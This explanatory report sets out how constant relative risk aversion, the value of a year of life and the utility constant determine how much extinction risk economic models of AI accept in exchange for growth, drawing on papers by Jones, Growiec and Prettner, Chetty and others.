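# Constant relative risk aversion in models of catastrophic technology risk

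## The question the models ask and the terms they use

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) is the assumption that a person has the same attitude to a gamble over a given share of their spending, such as half, whether they are poor or rich. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly they dislike such gambles. Economists mostly use the assumption to study everyday subjects like saving and investment, but in the last few years some have used it to work out how large a risk of human extinction a new technology could be worth.

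The technology in these models is usually AI, though the mathematics would be the same for any other. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works through a typical case. AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year instead of the usual 2, so that after forty years everyone consumes about 55 times as much as they do now. Each of those years also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, a figure Jones says he made up. Over forty years, that comes to about a one-in-three chance of extinction. The question is whether the growth is worth that risk and, if forty years is too long, whether four years would be acceptable.

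The question is easier to think about if we leave out time and consider a button that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise makes everyone many times richer from then on. Most of the models are designed to find the *risk cutoff*, the largest p at which pressing the button still raises expected welfare. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask almost the same question about AI, and also ask how much it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk.

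According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. Anyone who picks such a cap has taken a position on the button, whether or not they used a utility function.

### Keeping score

Economists compare a gamble with a sure thing by giving each outcome a score, called its *utility*. They multiply each score by the probability of that outcome and add up the results to get the gamble's *expected utility*. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Meyer and Meyer (2006), in *Measuring Risk Aversion*, credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work with making this a standard tool.

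An extra thousand dollars adds much more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's, as Jones explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, and in these models it is the only reason people dislike risk. Someone with $75,000 would turn down an even bet to win or lose $25,000, because losing would lower their utility more than winning would raise it.

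The *social planner* is an imaginary person who decides on everyone's behalf and tries to maximize total expected welfare. Economists use the planner to work out what would be best for everyone before considering who will actually decide. In Jones's version, the planner adds up everybody's utility. Population size does not affect the answer, because each person gains the same amount from growth and loses the same amount if the world ends, so a larger population increases the total gain and the total loss in the same proportion.

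*Discounting* means giving welfare less weight the further in the future it is. With a discount rate of ρ a year, the planner multiplies utility t years from now by e^(−ρt). Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 percent to 5 percent. A year of life a century from now counts for 82 percent of a year today at the lowest rate and less than 1 percent at the highest (both calculated here). Extinction eliminates those later years, so a planner who discounts heavily counts extinction as a smaller loss.

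The risk of extinction also works like a discount rate, because future welfare is worth less today if there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a discount rate for the whole population equal to the individual death rate plus the yearly extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

The *hazard rate* is the probability per year (or per month) that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over some period add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). This is less than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. Gan takes a hazard of 0.01 a month, which is also the AI Futures Project's example cap. Over a year, these hazards add up to 0.12 and give a probability of about 11 percent. The gap grows with H. In Jones's example, the hazards add up to 0.40 over forty years and give a probability of 33 percent.

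In the second half of his paper, Jones switches from a hazard rate to a one-off risk, which the world runs when it adopts the technology. It helps to check which kind of number a paper reports, because a one-off risk of 5 percent is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in total, while a hazard of 5 percent a year gives an 86 percent chance over forty years (calculated here).

### The CRRA formula

None of this settles what the scores should be. Under CRRA, the utility of a year in which a person consumes c is

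u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)  if γ ≠ 1

u(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1

where log is the natural logarithm. The case γ = 1 needs its own line because the first formula would divide by zero there. Growiec and Prettner write θ for γ.

These models include a *utility constant*, ū, so that being alive can score above being dead, which has a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the other term in the formula is negative, so without ū every life, however comfortable, would score below death. In most of economics ū doesn't matter, because people survive in every outcome and adding the same number to every outcome changes no decision. Once extinction is a possible outcome, ū matters a great deal, because it is added only to the outcomes in which people survive.

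The definition of γ comes from the 1960s. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, set out a measure of how much a person dislikes small risks, and also looked at risks as a proportion of everything the person owns. Kenneth Arrow published his own account a year later. Their measure of relative risk aversion is

γ = −c·u″(c)/u′(c)

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, and u″(c) is the rate at which that value changes as consumption rises. Because u″(c) is negative for anyone who dislikes risk, the minus sign makes γ positive. γ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. For most utility functions, this percentage depends on how rich the person already is. For CRRA, u′(c) = c^(−γ) and u″(c) = −γc^(−γ−1), so the c's cancel and the formula gives γ at every level of consumption. If a person's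 consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

Suppose someone has an even chance of living on $50,000 a year or on $100,000 a year. The guaranteed income they would find equally good depends on γ. If γ is 0, they don't mind risk, and that income is the average, $75,000. It falls to about $70,700 if γ is 1, about $66,700 if γ is 2, and about $63,200 if γ is 3 (all calculated here).

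When γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, so the guaranteed income is $66,667, the value of c for which 1/c is the average of 1/50,000 and 1/100,000. This person would give up about $8,300 a year on average to avoid the uncertainty, an amount economists call the *risk premium*. Someone with γ = 10 would accept about $54,000, only $4,000 more than the lower income in the gamble. If both incomes in the gamble were ten times larger, all these amounts would be too, which is what "constant relative" means.

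Meyer and Meyer report that published estimates of people's γ range from near zero to almost 100. They attribute much of the spread to researchers measuring different things, such as wealth in one study and farm profits in another. In the catastrophe models, c is always consumption, and the values of γ are much closer together. Growiec and Prettner use 0.7 to 2, and Jones uses 1 to 3. The utility curve still changes shape within this narrower range.

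### The two ends of the curve

The table shows the utility of a year of life at various levels of consumption, with today's level set to 1. As in Jones, ū is chosen so that a year of life for an average American today has a utility of 6 for any value of γ. The entries were calculated for this report from the formula.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | −3.0 | −43.5 |
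| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | just under 6.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 | just under 6.5 |
| Ceiling | none | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, making everyone a hundred times richer raises utility from 6 to 6.99, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Economists call this *bounded utility*. It holds for every γ above 1, and the upper bound is ū, which is 7 in this example. With log utility (γ = 1), there is no upper bound, and utility keeps rising slowly as wealth grows.

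How much extinction risk a planner should accept depends heavily on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Jones finds that, with the same technology and the same 1 percent yearly hazard, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) should accept a one-in-three cumulative chance of extinction, while a planner with γ = 2 should accept only about 4 percent.

When γ is 1 or higher, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. When γ is below 1, utility has a lower bound but no upper bound, as the University of Oslo's short course note *CRRA-utility* (2013) sets out. Log utility, the case where γ = 1, has neither bound.

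Some of the scores at low consumption are implausible. Death scores zero, so a score of −3 means that a person with γ = 2 would be better off dead than living on a tenth of what an average American consumes. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, and people in those countries presumably don't think they would be better off dead. The formula works reasonably well near today's consumption, but there is no particular reason to trust it far below that level.

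### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

That oddity does little harm in a model where the only bad outcome is extinction, because everyone is either dead, which counts as zero, or richer than before, and nobody lives at the bottom of the curve. But many catastrophes would leave survivors. Growiec and Prettner use the term *existential risk* for both human extinction and futures in which people survive but remain permanently in a far worse state.

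Raising γ increases the loss from a collapse but not the loss from extinction. In the table, the loss from extinction is 6 units for each year of life lost at today's consumption, whatever the value of γ. The loss from a collapse that leaves everyone alive on a tenth of today's consumption is 2.3 units when γ is 1, 9 when γ is 2 and 49.5 when γ is 3. From γ = 2 upward, the collapse is therefore worse than extinction under the formula. A higher γ makes the planner more cautious about both risks because it shrinks the gain from taking them. With a collapse, it also increases the loss, which can grow without limit.

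*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models both extinction, which it assigns a utility of zero, and a "negative singularity", in which AI takes off and people survive but ordinary households consume less. As γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, rises, the utility lost from that drop in consumption grows without bound relative to the utility households gain if things go well.

Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between 10 percent of the population dying and a 10 percent chance of everyone dying, since each person has a 10 percent chance of death either way. Many people feel that the second is much worse because it could leave nobody alive. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk of extinction than Jones's does, at any value of γ.

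## Why constant relative risk aversion is the usual assumption

Economists settled on CRRA long before anyone applied it to extinction. Many other utility functions also rise with consumption and flatten out as people get richer, but economists chose this one mostly for reasons that came from studying saving and growth.

### Doubling every outcome

Suppose someone is choosing between two gambles over consumption, and we multiply every outcome in both gambles by k. When γ isn't 1, the part of utility that depends on consumption becomes

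(kc)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) = k^(1−γ) · c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Multiplying consumption by a positive number k in every outcome multiplies each gamble's expected utility by k^(1−γ), which is also positive, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. With log utility, log(kc) = log k + log c, so the change adds log k to every expected utility and again preserves the ranking. Economists call this property *scale invariance*.

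CRRA is the only family of smooth utility functions that has this property. If a 1 percent rise in consumption always lowers marginal utility by γ percent, marginal utility must be proportional to c^(−γ). Integrating marginal utility gives the CRRA formula plus a constant, ū. This constant doesn't affect any decision as long as the person survives in every outcome.

Scale invariance fails when one of the outcomes is death. Suppose a person with γ = 2 and ū = 7 consumes 1, today's average, and can double that by accepting a 10 percent chance of death. If death counts as 0, a year at their current consumption has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, so they refuse. For someone who consumes half as much, the current utility is 5 and the same gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so they accept (both calculated here). The gambles in catastrophe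 models also include death as an outcome, so scale invariance is a weak reason to use CRRA for them.

### Steady growth

CRRA also fits an economy that grows at a constant rate. Suppose that people can save at an interest rate r and that their consumption grows at a rate g. Someone who saves a little today gets e^r times as much a year later. They will be richer by then, so each unit will be worth only e^(−γg) times as much to them, and they also discount it by e^(−ρ) because it comes later. They have no reason to save more or less when these effects cancel out:

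e^r · e^(−γg) · e^(−ρ) = 1, which gives r = ρ + γg

With a discount rate of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent if γ is 1, 5 percent if γ is 2 and 7 percent if γ is 3. If growth rose to 10 percent, as in Jones's example, these rates would become 11, 21 and 31 percent (all calculated here). People with a high γ expect to have little use for extra money once they are much richer, so they save only if the interest rate is very high.

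If γ rose as people got richer, interest rates would keep rising for as long as growth continued. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), for example, where attitudes depend on the sum of money at stake, γ doubles whenever consumption doubles. Rich countries have grown for more than a century without such a rise in interest rates, which is some evidence that γ hasn't risen much with income.

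### Simple sums

The third attraction of CRRA is convenience. If consumption starts at c₀ and grows at g forever, total discounted utility is

W = ū/ρ + c₀^(1−γ) / [(1−γ)(ρ + (γ−1)g)]  if γ ≠ 1

W = (ū + log c₀)/ρ + g/ρ²  if γ = 1

Since extinction risk works like a discount rate, the planner can include a constant hazard by adding it to ρ.

In these formulas, the effect of faster growth on W depends heavily on γ. If ρ is 1 percent, c₀ is 1, and ū is chosen so that a year of life today has a utility of 6, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent increases W from 667 to 691 when γ is 2, but doubles it from 800 to 1,600 when γ is 1 (calculated here).

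The first formula works only if ρ + (γ−1)g is positive. This is always true when γ is above 1, but a low γ combined with fast growth can make W infinite. With γ = 0.7 and growth of 10 percent, W is finite only if the discount rate is above 3 percent.

Growiec and Prettner give similar reasons for using CRRA, saying that it is easy to work with and to interpret. They also call its use for existential risk "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

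### Estimates of γ

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 and say this reflects most of the estimates in the three papers they cite. Only one of those papers estimates risk aversion directly, and its central estimate is 1.

*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006) infers the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, from how much people work. If someone's only income is wages and their wage rises by 1 percent, an extra hour of work buys 1 percent more. But the person is also 1 percent richer, so each unit of consumption is worth γ percent less to them. The reward for the extra hour therefore changes by (1 − γ) percent. If γ is well above 1, people should cut their hours sharply when their wages rise, but studies of labour supply mostly find that they don't.

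People might, however, value consumption more when they are working, in which case a person with a high γ might keep working long hours despite being richer. To see how large this effect could be, Chetty looked at how much people's spending falls when they lose their jobs. It falls by less than 10 percent, and much of that seems to be because they lack insurance. He concluded that the effect is too small to reconcile a high γ with the hours people work.

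Using 33 sets of estimates from earlier studies, Chetty found an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. Allowing for the largest plausible link between work and the value of consumption raised the average to 0.97. He rounds this to a central estimate of 1, with an upper bound of 2. Values near 2 are still possible. For the US economy as a whole, where income from capital is about half of income from labour, γ would be 1.5 if higher wages left hours unchanged, and 1.94 with the largest plausible link. But these results provide little evidence that γ is above 1.

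The other two papers are about the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how readily people shift consumption between dates. Under CRRA this elasticity equals 1/γ. Rearranging the interest rate equation gives g = (r − ρ)/γ, so when interest rates rise by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/γ points. In *Recitation 12*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Struyven (2012) lists the assumptions needed to test this on data, including that utility in one period doesn't depend on consumption in another.

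Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988) applied the test to the twentieth-century United States and found no strong evidence that the elasticity is above zero. Even an elasticity of 0.1 would make γ equal to 10, far outside the range of 0.7 to 2 that Growiec and Prettner use. But Guvenen's *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* points out that models designed to match growth and business cycles usually need an elasticity close to 1. He argues that the two findings are compatible because most households own no stocks and the elasticity differs between households. If he is right, there is no single elasticity to put into the formula, and an estimate from total consumption may not describe the people who do most of the saving.

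Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) gathered a much larger set of estimates in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, with 1,021 from 92 studies, all based on how consumption moves with asset returns. They left out studies that assume the elasticity is 1/γ, since it's unclear whether those studies measure γ or the elasticity. They also collected 446 values that other economists had assumed in their models.

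| γ, according to Elminejad and colleagues | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Average published estimate | 7.5 | 45 |
| Median published estimate | 1.3 | 17.8 |
| Average after correcting for publication bias | about 1 | 2 to 7 |
| Median value assumed in models | 6 | 6 |

*Publication bias* here means that researchers are more likely to report some results than others. A negative estimate of γ looks like a mistake, so a researcher who gets one will probably try a different method or leave it out. An estimate equally far above the true value doesn't look obviously wrong, so it gets published and pushes up the average. Elminejad and colleagues found that the most precise estimates cluster around 1 and the less precise ones are mostly higher, which is the pattern this bias would produce.

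The corrected figures for finance vary widely with the method of correction, from 0.6 to 11. The figures for economics vary less, from about 0.4 to 1.2.

The gap between the two fields comes mostly from what researchers are trying to explain. Finance researchers mainly study asset prices. Stocks have paid much more than safe assets, and total consumption varies little from year to year, so if risk aversion is the whole reason for the difference in returns, people must be very risk averse. Chetty says insurance studies also tend to find a high γ, and he thinks something besides diminishing marginal utility must be making people cautious in these markets.

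Labour supply evidence is more useful for catastrophe models than evidence from asset prices, because the models use γ to calculate how much better life gets when people become far richer, which depends on how quickly marginal utility diminishes. If investors avoid stocks for reasons other than diminishing marginal utility, a γ estimated from stock prices will be wrong for this purpose.

Chetty also describes an argument by Louis Kaplow that directly involves the risk of death. If marginal utility falls quickly, rich people gain little from consuming more and should pay very large sums for safety. When someone's consumption doubles, the amount they would pay to avoid a small risk of death rises by a factor of 4.3 with γ = 2 and the same ū as before, and by a factor of 2.2 with γ = 1 (both calculated here). Data on how spending on safety rises with income can therefore put a limit on γ.

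### Small gambles

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows why we can't measure relative risk aversion by seeing which small bets people take.

Suppose you turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If diminishing marginal utility is the reason, the $11 you might gain is worth no more to you than the $10 you might lose. The average dollar gained is then worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar lost. Since each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the top dollar in this range of only $21 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the bottom one.

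If you would still turn down the bet when you were $21 richer, your marginal utility must fall by the same fraction over the next $21. After about $900, an extra dollar would be worth less than 2 percent of what it was worth at the start (calculated here), which is a faster fall than anyone experiences. Rabin proves that someone who turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich they are, must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount at all.

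Under CRRA, someone with $50,000 would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 only if their γ were at least about 45. With a γ of 45, they would also accept a guaranteed $50,800 a year in place of an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year (both figures calculated here).

Rabin gets similar results without assuming that people turn down the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with $340,000 who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at any wealth below $350,000 would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Rich people turn down small bets too. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, describes a study in which 71 percent of a bank's private wealth clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, refused a small favourable bet.

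Rabin's own explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, whatever their total wealth. This may describe well how people bet, but we can infer little from it about how much happier they would be with fifty times as much to spend. The very high values of γ inferred from small bets are therefore no guide to the value a planner should use.

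### Does γ stay constant?

Even the evidence from larger choices is hard to reconcile with a single γ for everyone. Elminejad and colleagues find that studies of stockholders and wealthy households report substantially lower values. γ may fall as people get richer, or people with a low γ may be more willing to buy stocks. It is hard to tell which by comparing different people at one time.

The way researchers estimate γ from experiments also has a technical problem. People don't always choose the same option when they face the same choice twice, so researchers usually assume that choices are noisy and that the chance of picking the better option rises with the difference in utility. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when combined with CRRA.

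In one example, Anne has a γ of 0.8 and Bob has a γ of 0.3. Each can have $10 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $16. The model predicts that Anne, who is more risk-averse, will pick the safe option 65 percent of the time and Bob 62 percent. When all the amounts are tripled, it predicts 69 percent for Anne and 74 percent for Bob, so the less risk-averse person picks the safe option more often.

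The cause is the factor k^(1−γ) from the start of this section. Tripling the stakes leaves each person's ranking of the options unchanged, but it multiplies the difference in utility by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or about 2.16, for Bob. Both prefer the safe option, and Bob's preference is now much larger relative to the noise. For someone with a γ of 2, tripling the stakes would shrink the difference to a third, so the model would predict that they choose their less preferred option more often when more money is involved (all figures calculated here).

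Sung and Wincelberg prove that a better model of the noise can't solve this problem, even if the noise differs between people and, within mild limits, between choices. They recommend other utility functions that don't have the problem, such as a mixture of two CRRA functions. They also cite an experiment by David Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose safer options more often, as common sense suggests.

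This affects the estimates of γ that planners rely on, because fitting γ to small stakes may produce a different ranking of people than fitting it to stakes three times as large. It doesn't affect the planner in a catastrophe model, who makes no mistakes.

### A fifty-fold rise

Evidence from changes in consumption that people have lived through puts γ at roughly 1 to 3, with the better evidence nearer 1. Those changes are much smaller than the ones in the models. Growiec and Prettner assume long-run growth of 1.75 percent a year, and a century at that rate raises consumption a little less than sixfold (calculated here), compared with 55-fold in Jones's example.

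The gap between the United States and the least developed countries is about as wide, but it lies below today's American consumption. A γ of 2 gives implausible scores to lives at the bottom of that gap, which is a reason to doubt that γ is that high throughout the range. Those scores aren't evidence about γ above today's American level.

One person might have a γ of 1 up to five times today's average consumption and a γ of 2 beyond that, while another has a γ of 1 throughout. A 55-fold rise from today's average would add 2.5 to the first person's yearly utility and 4.0 to the second's. Further growth would keep adding to the second person's utility, but no amount of wealth could raise the first person's total gain above 2.6 (all calculated here). They would still make exactly the same choices about work, saving and insurance as long as neither could end up with more than five times today's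 average.

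## How the coefficient limits the risk worth taking

The button described earlier kills everyone with probability p and otherwise makes everyone permanently richer. The largest p worth accepting depends on how much more money improves life, which γ determines, and on how much people lose by dying. Calculating that loss requires values for both γ and the utility constant, ū.

### The value of a year of life

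Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, shows why economists can give death a utility of zero without claiming to know anything about it. In his model, a person gets utility a(c) if they live and a constant M if they die. Subtracting M from both outcomes shifts the expected utility of every gamble by the same amount, so no choice changes. Death then has a utility of zero, and living has a utility of u(c) = a(c) − M, the gap between the two. In the CRRA formula, ū sets the size of this gap.

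Since ū affects only choices that involve some risk of death, economists estimate it from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. In an earlier study, Rosen and Richard Thaler found that workers earned about $4 a week more, in 1968 dollars, for each extra 1-in-1,000 chance of dying at work that year. Over a 50-week year, a thousand workers who each took that extra risk would earn an extra $200 each, or $200,000 together, and on average one more of them would die. Economists call this $200,000 the *value of a statistical life*.

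The figures in use today are much higher. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones teaches, the US government generally values a life at $10 million in setting health, safety and environmental rules. Jones divides this by 40, the years a 40-year-old might have left, and gets $250,000 for each year of life. He puts average American consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

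In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year alive. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into dollars, and dividing the result by c gives v, the value of that year in years of consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be 1. It is higher because marginal utility diminishes, so the last dollar people spend is worth less to them than their average dollar.

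Putting CRRA utility into this definition gives

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)  if γ ≠ 1

v(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1

If today's average consumption is 1, then v is 6 when ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. With log utility, ū is 6.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones point out that many earlier papers on the value of life had no such constant. Without it, those papers could only use a γ between 0 and 1.

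### The cutoff for one gamble

Suppose people consume c₀ now and survivors will consume c₁. The planner presses the button if its expected utility, (1 − p)·u(c₁) + p·0, is higher than u(c₀), the utility of carrying on as before. At the risk cutoff, p*, the two are equal, which gives

p* = 1 − u(c₀)/u(c₁)

When γ is 2, for example, doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoff, because consumption stays constant after the decision either way, so discounting scales the utility of both options equally. The table shows the cutoffs for larger gains and other values of γ (all calculated here).

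| Survivors' consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times today's | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Another way of writing the cutoff makes it easier to see what γ does. If survivors become k times richer, their gain in each year, measured in years of current consumption as v is, equals

G = (1 − k^(1−γ))/(γ−1), or log k if γ = 1

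and the cutoff is

p* = G/(G + v)

The planner weighs G, what people gain if they survive, against v, what they lose if they don't. If consumption doubles, G is 0.69 when γ is 1, 0.5 when γ is 2 and 0.375 when γ is 3.

When the gain is small, γ hardly affects the cutoff. If the technology raises consumption by 1 percent, G is almost exactly 0.01, and the cutoff is between 0.16 and 0.17 percent for all three values of γ (calculated here). Workers who take slightly riskier jobs for slightly more pay make choices on about this scale, so their wages are good evidence about v but almost no evidence about γ.

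### The ceiling

When γ is above 1, G can't grow forever. As k increases, k^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero and G approaches 1/(γ−1). The cutoff then approaches

1/(1 + (γ−1)v)

If extra consumption is a technology's only benefit, no amount of it can justify a risk above this ceiling. Jones derives the same expression as part of the formula for his multi-year model. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption brings the cutoff to 13 percent, and further growth can add only about 1.2 percentage points.

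The ceiling on the risk worth taking depends on the curvature of utility, γ, and the value of life, v, only through the product (γ−1)v. With γ at 2, raising v from 6 to 12 lowers the ceiling to 7.7 percent. Raising γ from 2 to 3 with v at 6 has the same effect. Much of the debate about these models is over γ, but v is also uncertain.

Rosen's estimate implies a v of about 2.8, but he warned that he didn't know how good his approximations were. He noted that estimates based on accident rates in whole industries, rather than in particular occupations, were up to five times as large. He also expected his figure to be too low, because people who take dangerous jobs probably value safety less than others do.

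Jones's figure of 6 also depends on some simple choices. He divides $10 million by 40 years without discounting the later ones. At a discount rate of 2 percent, Rosen's table equates the remaining life of a 42-year-old man with only 24.4 years, which would raise v to about 10 (calculated here). But *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) keeps the $10 million and uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000. A remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, and v falls to 4.5 if we again divide by 40.

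| Ceiling on acceptable risk (calculated here) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2.8 | 42% | 26% | 15% |
| v = 4.5 | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| v = 6 | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| v = 10 | 17% | 9% | 5% |

The value of a year of life also differs between people. When γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and a ceiling of 7 percent, while someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and a ceiling of 29 percent (calculated here). Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for much higher living standards.

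This reasoning fails for people who are poor enough. With γ = 2, v falls below 1 when consumption is below two-sevenths of today's average, or about $11,400 a year. Rosen showed that, according to the formula, such people would be better off with a higher risk of death. If 30 percent of a group living on $8,000 a year each died at random and the survivors divided the money of the dead, each survivor would have about $11,400, and expected utility would rise from 2 to 2.45 (calculated here). Hardly anyone would want to join such a lottery, which is one more reason not to trust the formula far below today's average consumption.

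One objection is that the ceiling only restates an assumption. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader remarks that people with bounded utility don't care much about enormously wonderful futures, so they won't give up much to reach them. This is correct. Setting γ at 2 and v at 6 rules out every risk above 14.3 percent for any technology that offers only consumption. The formula is still useful because it shows how low the ceiling is for a given γ, which is hard to guess. Few people who choose a γ of 3 for a model of saving would realise that, with v at 6, it also implies refusing unlimited wealth at an 8 percent risk of death.

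### What changes at γ = 1

When γ is 1 or below, G has no upper limit, and the cutoff can rise to any risk short of certain death. Jones finds it unappealing that a planner should accept any risk below 100 percent in return for infinite consumption. He says his view fits with economists' usual focus on γ above 1.

The jump from 14.3 percent to 100 percent in the bottom row of the first table can give the impression that something dramatic happens at γ = 1. For any gain that people could actually receive, the cutoff changes smoothly:

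| Survivors' consumption (cutoffs calculated here) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10.7% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Ten times today's | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Even a planner with log utility accepts an enormous risk only for an enormous gain. The planner would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction only if survivors became about 400 times richer, and a 90 percent chance only if they became about 3 × 10²³ times richer (both calculated here). The 100 percent cutoff for infinite consumption is therefore a weak objection to log utility, since no technology can deliver infinite consumption. The 28 percent cutoff for a tenfold gain is a more useful test because such a gain is easier to imagine. A reader who finds 28 percent far too high has a reason to prefer a larger γ or a larger v.

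### Spending on survival

The same v(c) can be used to work out how much people should spend on staying alive. Hall and Jones wanted to explain why Americans devoted 5.2 percent of their total spending to health in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. In their simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between consumption and health care, and health care makes their life longer. The best division satisfies

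health spending / consumption = η·v(c)

where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent.

Suppose η is 0.03, an illustrative value chosen here. If v is 6, health spending should be 0.18 times consumption, or about 15 percent of income. If consumption then doubles, v rises to 6.7 with γ = 1, 13 with γ = 2 and 25.5 with γ = 3. The best share of income to spend on health rises to 17, 28 or 43 percent respectively (calculated here). Hall and Jones explain that a third car or another television adds little to a rich person's life, whereas an extra year of life lets them enjoy what they already have for longer.

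In reality, η falls as health spending grows, because the most effective treatments come first. Hall and Jones used fifty years of American data on deaths and health spending to estimate how quickly it falls. In their full model, if γ is close to 1, the fall in η outweighs the rise in v, and the best share of income to spend on health declines over time. With their preferred γ of 2, the share rises, and in most of their simulations it exceeds 30 percent by 2050. People should therefore spend a growing share of their income on survival as they get richer, but only if utility is curved enough.

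A planner facing the button becomes more cautious as people get richer, for the same reason. With γ = 2, the largest risk worth taking to double consumption is 7.7 percent at today's average. Once everyone is twice as rich, the largest risk worth taking to double it again is 3.7 percent (calculated here).

Hall and Jones's theory can be checked against data on the value of a statistical life. Under CRRA, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v percent. Hall and Jones cite work by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, and by James Hammitt and colleagues, which suggests that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. If v is 6 and consumption grows as fast as income, γ would be about 1.8 (calculated here). That is well above Chetty's central estimate of 1 from working hours. Hall and Jones also cite Chetty to support a γ of 2, but that is his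 upper bound.

Within the United States, however, people's health spending rises much less than in proportion to their income. Hall and Jones suspect this is because insurance limits people's choices. That is plausible, but these data don't support their theory as they stand.

### From small risks to large ones

The main objection to all these cutoffs is that the evidence for v comes from tiny risks. Thaler and Rosen measured the pay for an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, and a planner who uses v to justify a 10 percent risk is applying it to a risk a hundred times larger. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues that economists are wrong to look for a single value of life, and that a single number is especially misleading if what people will pay depends on the size of the change in risk.

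Multiplying the value of life by the size of a risk overstates what people would pay to avoid it when the risk is large. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average annual income per person in the United States. Avoiding a 10 percent chance would be worth $1 million, more than many people could pay. Jones uses the $100,000 figure to show that large spending on AI safety could make sense, but his 2025 paper doesn't rely on multiplication alone. A simple approximation in the paper suggests spending 40 percent of GDP on reducing AI risk, which Jones says is too large for the approximation to be valid. His full model, with γ = 2, gives 15.8 percent.

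The cutoff formula avoids this mistake. It uses the evidence from small risks only to find the slope of the utility curve at today's consumption, relative to the gap between today's utility and the utility of death. The shape of the curve then determines how much larger gains are worth. The table compares the rise in consumption that would make up for various risks of death with the rise found by multiplying each risk by v. All figures were calculated for this report.

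| Risk of death | Multiplying by v = 6 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | no rise is enough |

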